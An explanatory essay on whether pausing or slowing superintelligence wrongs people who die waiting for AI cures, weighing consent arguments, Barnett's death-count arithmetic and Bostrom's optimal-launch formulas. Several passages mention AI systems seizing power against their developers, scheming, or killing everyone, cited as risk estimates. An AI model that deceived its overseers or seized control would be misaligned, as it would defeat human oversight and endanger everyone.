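# Stopping or delaying advanced AI as a cost imposed without consent

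## The charge against building AI and the same charge against stopping it

Several AI companies aim to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Many researchers, and the heads of some of these companies, think it could cause human extinction. Critics therefore accuse the developers of risking people's lives without their consent. Defenders of AI development reply that superintelligence might also cure the diseases that kill most people, so anyone who stops or delays it leaves people to die without their consent too. Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, make this reply, here called the delay argument, and so do some philosophers who are not accelerationists.

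### The charge, and the charge turned round

The critics' case has four steps.

1. The developers of superintelligence expose everyone on Earth to a risk of death.
2. They have not asked the people they expose.
3. Nobody can opt out.
4. It is wrong to impose a grave risk on people without their consent.

The first step holds even if doom is unlikely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and point out that the nuclear industry guards strictly against dangers hundreds of times less likely. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply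 Confused*, is blunter, advising anyone building a thing that might kill everyone to "maybe stop doing that". One of his headings calls such work "deontologically evil", which means wrong whatever good might come of it.

On the second step, no developer has asked the people at risk for their consent, and opinion polls are the nearest thing to an answer. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, reports a poll in which 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The poll covered only one country, and it was not a vote. The third step is harder to dispute, because an AI catastrophe would kill people who have never used a chatbot as well as the engineers who caused it.

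The argument's moral force comes mostly from the fourth step, especially the word "grave". Every driver puts pedestrians at some small risk, and nobody thinks drivers need each pedestrian's permission. So a developer can accept the principle and still deny that the risk is large enough to fall under it. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues roughly this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He thinks careful builders can make the risks very small, and he rejects the picture of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds.

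One can make the same argument against a halt. Those who stop AI leave everyone exposed to deaths that AI might have prevented, and they have not asked the people who will die. A patient cannot opt out of a worldwide ban, because no clinic anywhere will have the cure that AI might have produced. If it is wrong to impose a grave risk without consent, it looks just as wrong to impose this one.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the first of these mirrored steps most carefully. Yudkowsky and Soares, two prominent advocates of a ban, titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it, since about 170,000 people already die every day. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the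 best chance to jump*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, reverses the book's title in the same way. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits". His reason is partly personal, since his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

Developers expose people to a new danger, while those who halt development leave people exposed to an old one. Humanity also differs from Bostrom's heart patient, who decides for himself whether to have the operation, because there is no one person to ask. Whether either difference matters depends on how much the delay argument is supposed to prove.

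### Three things the delay argument might mean

On its weakest reading, the argument says that stopping AI would mean losses in lives and welfare, and that anyone deciding whether to stop must count them. This needs only two premises, that advanced AI would probably save lives and that a halt would postpone or prevent this. People who want a halt can agree with both. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, admit that their proposed ban "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities" and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They think the danger outweighs all that, so the dispute is about how large the losses and the danger are.

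The stronger harm claim is that those who stop AI *harm* the people who would have benefited, rather than merely failing to help them. This argument needs a premise about the difference between doing harm and allowing harm from another source. Someone who never donates to the local hospital lets patients go without, while someone who parks a truck across the ambulance entrance does something to them, even though the illness kills them in both cases. A defender of the harm claim has to show that halting AI is more like parking the truck.

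The consent claim is that stopping AI without people's consent wrongs them in the same way as endangering them without consent. Proving that delay harms people would not establish this, because many harms do not require consent. A baker who opens a better shop may ruin an older one across the street without needing the owner's permission. Defenders of the claim therefore need to explain why the losses from delay belong in the same category as endangerment rather than lost business. They also need to explain why a public decision, such as a law passed by an elected legislature, could not stand in for each person's consent.

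The three claims are easy to confuse. On its own, a figure for daily deaths supports only the cost claim. Even if the consent claim were true, it would not excuse the developers. It would mean that building AI and stopping it both wrong people, and the choice between them would have to rest on something else, perhaps the number of deaths on each side or a procedure for the public to authorise one of them. The following sections test each claim in turn.

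### Worse off than what, and who counts

Whether a halt to AI makes people worse off depends on the baseline, the state of affairs against which we measure gains and losses. Suppose a landlord promises to cut the rent in June and then changes his mind. His tenant is no worse off than she was in May, but she is worse off than she would have been had he kept his promise. Similarly, a person who dies of cancer during a halt is no worse off than people are today, but possibly much worse off than she would have been had the research continued. Bostrom argues that there is no "risk-free baseline", since a world without superintelligence has its own steady death rate and its own chance of catastrophe. He is surely right, but this does not settle which baseline determines whether somebody has suffered a harm.

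The answer also depends on whose lives count. A person-affecting view counts only effects on people who exist, or who will exist whatever we choose. An impersonal view also counts the value of lives that would exist only if we act in a certain way. If a couple is deciding whether to have a third child, their own happiness and that of their first two children matter on both views, but the happy life the third child would lead is itself a reason to have the child only on the impersonal view.

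An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. A permanent loss is one that can't be recovered from, like that of a farming family that has eaten its seed corn and has nothing left to plant. The deaths from disease that the delay argument is about are not an existential risk by this definition, however many there are, because humanity goes on.

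These distinctions influence the conclusion before anyone estimates any numbers. Bostrom notes that a person-affecting view emphasizes each person's own chance of dying, while an impersonal view makes existential risk the main concern. His paper adopts the person-affecting view and leaves the other for later work. An ill 80-year-old who cares only about people now alive has far more reason to resent a delay than someone thinking about the next thousand generations.

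### What "stopping" can mean

Proposals to stop AI differ in who stops, who makes them stop, and for how long. The delay argument bears quite differently on each.

A company can pause its own work. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) describes a conditional version. One leading company announces that it has stopped its research on making models more capable, and moves the staff to product work and to alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. If other companies do not pause in response, it resumes training. Irving was answering *Against SURA*, by the writer Scott Alexander (2026). SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", a strategy Alexander thinks would throw away the lead of the companies that care most about safety. He prefers a global pause or, failing that, a joint pause by the safety-minded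 companies for as long as their joint lead over the next competitor lasts. Irving also thinks Alexander oversimplifies the game theory. He argues that getting companies to agree to a conditional pause is not strictly easier than persuading them to pause, because they would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence, which companies seldom do.

Anthropic has gone some way in this direction without stopping. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) that the aim was to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each frontier model before using it to help build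 better ones.

Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the resulting delay would be very small. Using the model built by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group he writes for, he estimates that the pretraining delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he suspects the true figure is slightly higher. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect, pushing back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of fastest progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that the same 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result does not independently confirm Lifland's.

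The harm claim looks weak against a company's own pause. The company stops its own work and doesn't prevent anyone else from building, much like a surgeon who takes a month off. The cost claim still applies, but to a delay of days or weeks.

A government moratorium is binding, so it stops people who want to carry on. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States. It would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and some violations would carry prison terms of up to 20 years (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Other bills would halt the construction of data centers. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) names backers in both parties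 and lists complaints about electricity bills, pollution and noise rather than extinction. The delay argument applies to these bills too, because a delay can cause a patient to miss a cure whatever the law's motive.

A moratorium is closer than a company's pause to blocking help from reaching patients. But elected representatives have some claim to decide for their voters, which a company's board does not, though they have no such claim over patients in other countries. A halt in one country may also do less than either side supposes. Scher and colleagues guess that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, after which both the danger and the hope of cures would return.

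The delay argument applies most strongly to an international ban, because such a ban is meant to last and to leave no country where the work can continue. Yudkowsky and Soares want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Their treaty would have no end date, though Bostrom reads them as hoping that humanity will build superintelligence eventually. Scher and colleagues have drafted a similar agreement, to be led by the United States and China. It would prohibit training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what went into DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. People could keep using existing models, but medicine would lose whatever later ones would have added. Scher and colleagues expect that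 the halt might last for decades, in which case many people alive now would not live to see it end. Twenty years is more than two thousand times as long as the two or three days in Lifland's estimate.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a more limited proposal in October 2025, the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a prohibition on superintelligence alone, to last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and "strong public buy-in". The second condition makes building superintelligence depend on a form of public consent, but the statement sets no such condition for the prohibition. A defender of the consent claim will want to know why.

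The mildest proposals would let AI development continue, but more slowly and under conditions. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, call it "imperative" to continue building smarter AI, citing treatments for disease among other reasons, but they also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve (Faisal, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, 2026). Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" but wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a markedly stronger model to improve its successors. Gould and Bostock calculate that a 60-day wait would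 delay superintelligence by about four months, since research would continue with the previous model during the wait.

Conditions like these can delay AI very little or for a long time, depending on whether anyone can meet them. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), Alek Westover examines a scheme in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy, and must halt development until it does. He thinks nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case of that kind for a model capable enough to be dangerous. He expects that under commercial pressure the auditors would approve such models anyway, so the scheme would delay very little and protect nobody. If the auditors held firm, they would be imposing a moratorium with no end date, and the delay argument would apply to them as it does to Yudkowsky and Soares.

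## The accelerationist case that stopping AI kills people who never agreed

The best-known version of the delay argument comes from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), who wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that a suppressed AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

Andreessen's first sentence is the cost claim, and he gives it some support. He says medicine is in the stone age compared with what humans and machines could do together, and he lists causes of death he thinks AI could prevent, from car crashes to pandemics to friendly fire. His second sentence goes beyond even the harm claim, since murder normally means killing somebody on purpose. He offers no argument for it and never explains why someone who votes for a moratorium has killed a cancer patient rather than failed to save one. A health minister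 who cuts the budget for cancer research also lets people die who might have lived, and hardly anyone calls that murder.

Andreessen comes closest to complaining about consent when, in a list of "enemies", he accuses unelected experts of "playing God with everyone else's lives" without facing the consequences. Critics say much the same about AI companies, whose chief executives are also unelected. Both groups would face the consequences, since regulators can get cancers that AI might have helped cure, and an AI catastrophe would kill the executives too.

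A reply in Fortune (2023), published the day after the manifesto, asked about the lives that AI might end and whether anyone was seriously proposing to slow down AI in science and medicine. The manifesto doesn't answer the first question. The second implied that no one was, but Scher and colleagues have since drafted a treaty that would stop companies from training more capable general-purpose models, whatever their intended use.

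Andreessen has money at stake. He co-founded a16z, which invests in technology companies, and Masnick (2026) notes that he has sat for years on the board of Meta, which builds its own AI models. The firm still promotes the manifesto, and on January 1, 2026, it reposted a podcast episode in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discussed it. His interests are a reason to check his claims, but they don't show that the claims are false, since someone who sincerely expected AI to cure diseases would probably invest in it too.

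### Why caution might not be the neutral choice

Matthew Barnett makes a much more careful case. He also co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that wants AI to automate work, so he has a stake in the outcome. But people who have followed his writing disagree about how much his views changed after he started the company.

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) argues that we should judge AI, as we judge other choices, by the effects we can reasonably predict. Experts with plenty of data still disagree about what a housing policy will do over twenty or thirty years, and almost nobody would support a war for its supposed benefits over the next billion years. He thinks we can reasonably predict that AI will bring faster medical progress and greater prosperity to people now alive, but not how it will affect the distant future.

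Considering only near-term effects would still include the possibility that AI kills everyone in 2035. Barnett accepts this and counts the deaths of eight billion people as an absolute disaster. He rejects the enormous extra weight that some philosophers give to future generations, partly because he thinks AI systems could carry on civilization without us. Charlie Guthmann, who commented on the post, objects that Barnett can't claim not to know the harms and then take the benefits for granted.

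Barnett also argues that AI's dangers and benefits come from the same abilities. Nearly every story in which AI kills everyone assumes an extraordinarily capable AI. Yudkowsky's usual example is an AI that develops molecular nanotechnology, tiny machines at least as sophisticated as living cells. Barnett replies that people could "just as easily" direct such technology toward curing aging. He is right that it would be odd to fear an AI clever enough to take over the world while doubting that it could cure cancer.

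But "just as easily" is a much stronger claim. Another commenter points out that curing aging is a narrow goal, whereas humanity might die as a side effect of almost any goal that an AI pursued on a large enough scale. A laboratory that can engineer a lethal virus can probably also make a vaccine, but only the virus would cause a disaster if it leaked. Someone might also use a weaker AI to make a biological weapon long before any AI could cure aging.

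If Barnett is right about the shared abilities, a government can't ban the dangerous AI and keep the medical benefits. One reader suggested speeding up specialized tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, while slowing down general models. Barnett doubts that this would achieve much. He says more money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced widespread MRI scanners, because they depended on other industries, including large plants for liquefying helium. He expects that reversing aging will likewise need general-purpose AI agents that can do many kinds of work across the economy. But the MRI example also suggests that cures may come slowly, because people would still have to build the industries those cures depend on.

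Barnett also objects to the force a slowdown would require. Slowing down a whole society takes laws and penalties that restrict people's freedom to innovate, so he would presume in favor of liberty rather than treat caution as the obvious default. He sees no reason why Britain should have industrialized much more cautiously. This argument shows that a ban needs a justification, but not that it wrongs the patients who die waiting, because the people it coerces are developers. Barnett has tried to link the two by comparing an enforced pause to holding a gun to a surgeon's head. A presumption of liberty also tends not to hold when other people are in danger, as when a man keeps dynamite in a shed ten feet from his neighbors.

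When a critic asked who gave AI companies the right to risk eight billion lives, Barnett answered that he is not a deontologist, judges acts by their consequences, and doesn't find the distinction between acts and omissions very compelling. Another critic called it careless to impose the risk just because he personally found it acceptable. Barnett replied that, on his view of ethics, all moral decisions ultimately rest on what individuals find acceptable. He explained where he thinks morality comes from but didn't address the critic's complaint about who gets to decide.

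If it doesn't matter much that developers never asked for permission, the same is true of regulators. Barnett's answer therefore weakens the consent claim, and his case has to rest on the number of deaths.

### Eighty million lives against 680 million

In 2025, Barnett argued with a critic who had once written that even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe was enough to make the problem a priority. Barnett supposed that AI has a 2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and that a ten-year pause would halve that chance.

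If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the pause lowers each person's chance of dying in it by one percentage point. A one-in-a-hundred chance of saving all of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people amounts to about 82 million lives saved on average. But about 63 million people die each year, and the number is rising, so Barnett assumes an average of 68 million a year over the decade. If AI would have prevented all of those deaths, the pause would lead to 680 million deaths, or 8.3% of humanity, about eight times the average number saved.

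Different inputs can reverse the answer. The table below uses Barnett's death rate and his assumption that AI would prevent every death, but varies the length of the pause and the risk.

| Length of pause | Risk without the pause | Risk with it | Expected lives saved | Deaths during the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2% | 1% | 82 million | 680 million |
| 10 years | 2% | 0% | 164 million | 680 million |
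| 10 years | 20% | 10% | 820 million | 680 million |
| 2 years | 2% | 1% | 82 million | 136 million |
| 1 year | 2% | 1% | 82 million | 68 million |

Whether a pause is worthwhile depends mostly on the starting risk. To break even, a pause has to reduce the risk by about 0.8 percentage points for every year it lasts. A ten-year pause would therefore not be worthwhile at a starting risk of 2%, even if it made AI perfectly safe, but it would be at 20% if it halved the risk. Barnett himself puts the chance that AI directly causes human extinction within thirty years at about 4%. At that starting risk, a pause longer than about five years would not be worthwhile even if it eliminated the risk.

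The result doesn't depend on AI preventing every death. In Barnett's original example, the two sides balance if AI would have prevented only 12% of the deaths. The slow pace of medicine doesn't weaken the result much either. Guthmann thinks a new drug would need at least seven years to win approval even if AI invented it instantly. But if cures arrive some years after AI does, delaying AI by a decade still delays them by a decade, unless researchers can do the slow work during the pause.

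Barnett also counts every death equally, although most people who die in an ordinary year are old and extinction would kill children too. He defends this by assuming that AI will greatly extend human life, so an 80-year-old who dies before AI can do this loses many decades. If AI cured today's diseases but people still died at around 95, most of the 680 million would lose far fewer years than the average victim of extinction.

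Age also affects who would want a pause. The critic was in their mid-twenties, had little chance of dying soon, and thought slowing down was a great deal from a selfish point of view. Barnett replied that a typical American man of 25 has a 4.3% chance of dying before he turns 45. Barnett puts his own chance of being killed by AI in the next twenty years at about the same level. He also asked whether the critic had any elderly relatives.

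Another critic used the same kind of arithmetic and concluded in favor of a pause. The critic saw a 30% chance that AI systems would seize power against their developers' intentions, and thought a well-timed two-year pause might cut this by at least a third, or ten percentage points. If a takeover is as bad as three-fifths of humanity dying, the pause prevents an expected loss equivalent to 6% of humanity dying. The critic estimated the harm from delay at 0.5% of humanity a year, or 1% in total. The critic and Barnett hardly disagree about the chance of extinction, which the critic put at about 6% and Barnett at 4%. They differ much more on how bad a takeover would be for any survivors, and on whether pausing would help.

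Barnett thinks delaying AI would do very little to make it safer. Airplanes, elevators and anesthesia became safer because people used them widely, found out what went wrong and fixed it, and he expects the same of AI. In January 2026 he saw no evidence that the good behavior of current models was deceptive. His account of how technologies become safe is reasonable for most of them, but the process only works if people survive the accidents and can investigate them.

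He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. He would refuse to wait a decade to cut it by one point, a delay he now estimates would lead to nearly a billion deaths, well above his earlier estimate of 680 million. He has also admitted that his case "depends in large part on the risk being low". So someone could agree with all his ethical claims but still support a pause if they believed that the risk was 20% and that a pause would halve it.

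### Is it hypocritical to drive to work?

In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Nicholas Decker responds to people who don't think counting lives settles the matter. He says a deontologist would find it hard to oppose AI "without hypocrisy". Deontologists drive to work and talk to people like everyone else, even though they might run someone over or give someone the flu. So, he argues, it can't always be wrong to put other people's lives at risk. Decker thinks anyone who then argues about how much risk is too much has already become a consequentialist, someone who judges acts only by their results.

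He is right that nobody can live by a rule against imposing any risk on others, but the critics' rule forbids only grave risks, and even the worst car crash leaves almost everyone alive. Governments also make drivers take tests, obey speed limits and buy insurance, under laws that pedestrians can vote to change. Most pedestrians also benefit from cars and trucks, if only because trucks bring food to their shops. If the comparison with driving works, it seems to support licensing AI developers more than leaving them alone.

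Caring about numbers doesn't make someone a consequentialist either. Many countries set a legal limit on drivers' blood alcohol. Somebody had to choose that limit, but a drunk driver can't get off by proving that his trip did more good than harm. A critic of AI could similarly say that nobody may impose more than a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, however large the benefits. Decker's objection still has some force, because the critic would have to defend that figure and explain to a dying patient why it shouldn't be higher for her sake.

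Decker's view of death weakens the argument that delaying AI kills people. He describes extinction as "simply the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen". But if AI only let people live to 110, a pause would also just change the dates of deaths that were going to happen anyway. His argument works only if AI makes people more or less immortal. He believes everyone now alive would accept "some risk of death" in return for that, but he doesn't say how much risk, and he cites no survey.

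### Whether a pause would ever end

The newest arguments from opponents of a pause are mostly about timing. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) writes that AI has no realistic way of killing everyone for at least the next three years. He argues that an AI that wiped us out could not survive afterwards, because the robots it would need don't exist, and that training a better model takes too much computing power for an AI to improve its way to world domination in a few hours. If he is right, pausing now would lead to deaths and add very little safety. Like Alexander, he worries that a pause would throw away the careful companies' lead, and he thinks this would happen before the danger was real.

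Decker then argues that a pause would be permanent, because we will never know for certain that AI isn't scheming against us. But his closing example weakens this argument. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a visitor who hears the local people say "gavagai" whenever they see a rabbit. The visitor can never prove that the word means "rabbit", but he and the locals still manage to communicate, and Decker concludes that we must be content with communication being "solved enough". If developers can go ahead once alignment is solved enough, a government can lift a pause on the same evidence. Mechanize, Barnett's company, sponsored the post. Decker disclosed the sponsorship and promised that his views were independent of it.

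Amodei's objection to a pause, on November 30, was milder. As Lifland quotes him, his reasons were AI's "great benefits", the need to keep authoritarian states from building it first, and his belief that developers can make it safe. He added that Anthropic, which sells AI, would stop if it came to believe that developers couldn't make it safe. So he doesn't think the benefits would justify building AI that he believed nobody could make safe. Lifland doubts that the risk can become very small without many years of slowdown.

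On the same day, wolajacy gave an economic reason why a pause might never end. Progress in AI depends on better chips, which arrive steadily, and on huge investments, which depend on market sentiment. A pause would frighten investors away, and wolajacy thinks they would be hard to bring back.

If a pause meant that nobody ever built superintelligence, the number of lives lost in Barnett's calculation would rise from 680 million to all 8.2 billion people now alive, although they would still live out the ordinary lifespans that an early catastrophe would cut short. But the prediction that a pause would become permanent fits poorly with the hope that superintelligence could cure aging, because the prospect of a cure would give investors an excellent reason to come back as soon as the law let them.

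## Bostrom's calculation of how long people alive today should wait

Nick Bostrom's case for pressing ahead, unlike Barnett's, does not depend on a low risk of catastrophe. In the working paper that compares humanity to a heart patient, Bostrom calculates how many years of life the average person alive today would get from each course of action. If superintelligence could stop people from aging, a successful launch would add centuries to each of their lives, which can outweigh a risk many times higher than Barnett's 4%. Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it, then works out which launch date would give people the most years.

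### Now or never

Bostrom puts the average person's remaining life without superintelligence at 40 years, which is roughly the world's life expectancy (73) minus its median age (a little over 30). He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of those 20-year-olds die each year, mostly from accidents and other external causes. If that rate never rose with age, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

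Let *x* be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching then gives the average person (1 − *x*) × 1,400 expected years, and never launching gives 40. The two are equal when *x* is about 97%. Even with a 90% chance of extinction, the average person could expect 140 years, more than three times the 40 expected without a launch.

The break-even risk is much lower if people gain fewer years. If medicine added only 20 years, so that people had 60 years left instead of 40, it would be 33%. Bostrom also considers life getting better as well as longer. If each year after the launch were twice as good as a year now, the same 20-year gain would justify a risk of up to 67%.

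The 97% figure means only that the gamble is better than never building superintelligence. It isn't a recommendation to take the gamble now, because waiting may be better still if the risk is falling. Similarly, a hungry man may be right to cross thin ice rather than starve, but if the ice is getting thicker, he should wait as long as his food lasts.

### The best launch date

Waiting makes the launch safer if researchers use the time well, but people go on dying in the meantime. Bostrom combines the two effects in a formula for *E*, the number of years that a person now alive can expect to live if the launch happens *t* years from now:

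E(t) = (1 − e<sup>−m₀t</sup>)/m₀ + e<sup>−m₀t</sup> · (1 − p₀e<sup>−rt</sup>)/m₁

- m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch. An average of 40 remaining years corresponds to 1/40, or 0.025.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400, or about 0.0007.
- p₀ is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone.
- r is the rate at which safety work shrinks that probability. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.
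- e is the mathematical constant 2.718, and e<sup>−m₀t</sup> is the chance that the person is still alive at the launch.

A fall of 10% a year removes a tenth of the remaining risk, so a risk of 20% becomes 18% after one year. The first part of the formula is the time the person can expect to live before the launch. The second part is the chance of being alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow.

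The best launch date, t*, is the one that makes *E* as large as possible:

t* = (1/r) · ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, the best launch date is today. With the values above, (m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁) is about 5.37. An initial risk of 5% makes the bracketed quantity 0.27, so the best choice is to launch immediately. A risk of 20% makes it 1.07, whose logarithm is 0.071, and dividing that by 0.105 gives a wait of about eight months. A risk of 50% makes it 2.68, which gives a wait of 9.4 years.

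The effect of a single year's delay shows why. At a risk of 50%, the delay carries a 2.5% chance of dying and so losing an even chance of 1,400 years of life, an expected loss of 17.5 years. But it also cuts the risk from 50% to 45%, which gains about 70 expected years, so waiting is worthwhile. At a risk of 5%, a year's delay loses 33 expected years and gains only seven by cutting the risk to 4.5%.

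The benefit of these waits varies widely with the initial risk. At 20%, waiting eight months adds less than one year to an expected 1,120 years of life. At 50%, waiting 9.4 years raises the average person's expectation from 700 years to about 910, although about a fifth of the people now alive would die before the launch. A developer who launched immediately at that level of risk would therefore take about 210 expected years from the average person. If nobody launched for 50 years, the launch would be almost perfectly safe, but the average person now alive could expect only about 430 years, fewer than the 700 expected from an immediate launch at a 50% risk.

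The formula gives these waiting times at three speeds of safety progress:

| Risk of a launch today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | launch now | launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |
| 95% | 31.4 years | 15.5 years | 4.8 years |

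Bostrom says long waits make sense only when the risk starts very high and safety progress is neither rapid nor very slow. If progress is rapid, the work is soon done and a long wait is unnecessary, while if it is very slow, a long wait is often pointless because people's chance of dying during it grows faster than the risk from the launch falls.

The waiting times also don't show how much risk would remain at launch. If waiting is worthwhile at all, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If safety improves by 10% a year, this is 18.6%, whether the risk started at 20% or at 95%. That is slightly worse than the one-in-six risk in Russian roulette, though Bostrom objects to comparing building superintelligence to roulette because a roulette player isn't already dying of something else. If safety improves by only 1% a year, the acceptable risk is 69%.

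### Impatience, better lives and caution

The calculations so far give a year of life in the 31st century the same weight as next year. Some people care less about things that are further off, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3% a year, the 1,400-year life is worth about 33 years of life now, and the ordinary 40 years are worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as an ordinary remaining life, instead of 35 times as much. The break-even risk in the now-or-never comparison falls from 97% to 44%, and the best wait at an initial risk of 50% rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years.

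A better life after the launch shortens the wait. If life after the launch is twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years. But with the same discount rate and 10% safety progress, an immediate launch would make sense only at risks below 34%, even if life became infinitely good. Someone who cares only about reaching the new era still wants the best chance of getting there. A large enough improvement also reverses the effect of impatience, because an impatient person doesn't want to wait for the better life to begin.

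Bostrom then accounts for risk aversion. He says few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, even if they were offered a small bonus for doing so. One explanation is that an extra decade matters more to someone with 30 years left than to someone with 1,390. Based on studies in health economics, he assumes that the value of remaining life is proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74. On that assumption, a person should refuse the coin toss unless winning would multiply their remaining life by more than about 2.6.

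The table adds these changes one at a time, with the risk falling by 10% a year:

| Assumptions | Best wait at 20% initial risk | Best wait at 50% initial risk |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| And life twice as good after launch | launch now | 6.7 years |
| And caution about gambles | about 1 year | 8.4 years |

The changes partly cancel out, and none of them lengthens the wait from a few years to several decades. Bostrom reasonably calls the result robust to such adjustments. But in all four rows he assumes that superintelligence will more or less abolish aging, that people care only about those now alive, and that safety improves at a steady rate, an assumption he drops elsewhere.

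### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Superintelligence has not been built yet, so Bostrom divides the time before its launch into two phases. In the first, safety researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which of their techniques will still work later. The second begins once the full system exists and its developers are delaying its launch. Researchers can then study it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their work.

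Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at this point. He supposes that safety progress is very rapid for some weeks or months, fast for about another year, roughly back to its earlier pace for several years, and very slow indefinitely after that.

Suppose the finished system has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and researchers can halve this in the first year. Under the basic formula, waiting is worthwhile at that rate of progress if the risk is above 3.4%, so the developers should pause. After a year the risk is 10%. If researchers can then cut the remaining risk by only 10% a year, the threshold rises to 18.6%, and the developers should launch. The pause ends because safety research has slowed, and the system may still be quite dangerous.

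In Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause usually lasts months or a few years. When the decision-maker can also choose the length of the first phase, hurrying through it to reach the windfall sooner is often best. His motto for the whole strategy is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one case where superintelligence would normally become possible in five years, the best launch date is 1.3 years away.

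He next supposes that nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. The risk might be anything from 1% to 99%, and researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails a test 20% of the time. The tests are good at exposing very dangerous systems but poor at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% one. Developers in this case need a rule for responding to the results instead of a fixed launch date. The best rule usually leads to a launch within a year or two, unless the system keeps failing. Bostrom adds that testing is valuable only if the people in charge let the results change their decision.

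This last condition is hard to meet. A company that has raced to finish first would have to stop just when launching had become most profitable, and Bostrom notes that the leading developers are at most a few months ahead of one another. He also lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause could go wrong. When he put the paper online for discussion, one commenter compared a similar strategy to driving at a cliff edge and pulling the handbrake at the last second. The windfall is also an assumption, since nobody has yet studied a superintelligence. If researchers learn little from the finished system, hurrying to build it only exposes everyone to the danger sooner.

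Bostrom also considers what would happen if the death rate changed during the pause. Systems just short of superintelligence might help people make biological weapons or set off a major war, which would be a reason to keep the pause short. They might also improve medicine, but he doubts this would save many lives quickly, because new treatments need clinical trials and then time to reach most of the world.

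### The same formula with a different danger

Binder published a simpler version of the timing problem in 2021. In this model, humanity can launch superintelligence now and risk a disaster, or wait and risk being destroyed by something else first, such as nuclear war. The best time to launch is when the yearly percentage gain in the chance of a successful launch has fallen to the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. If safety work cuts the launch risk by 10% a year, and other dangers have a 0.1% chance of wiping out humanity each year, the best time to launch is when the launch risk has fallen to about 1%.

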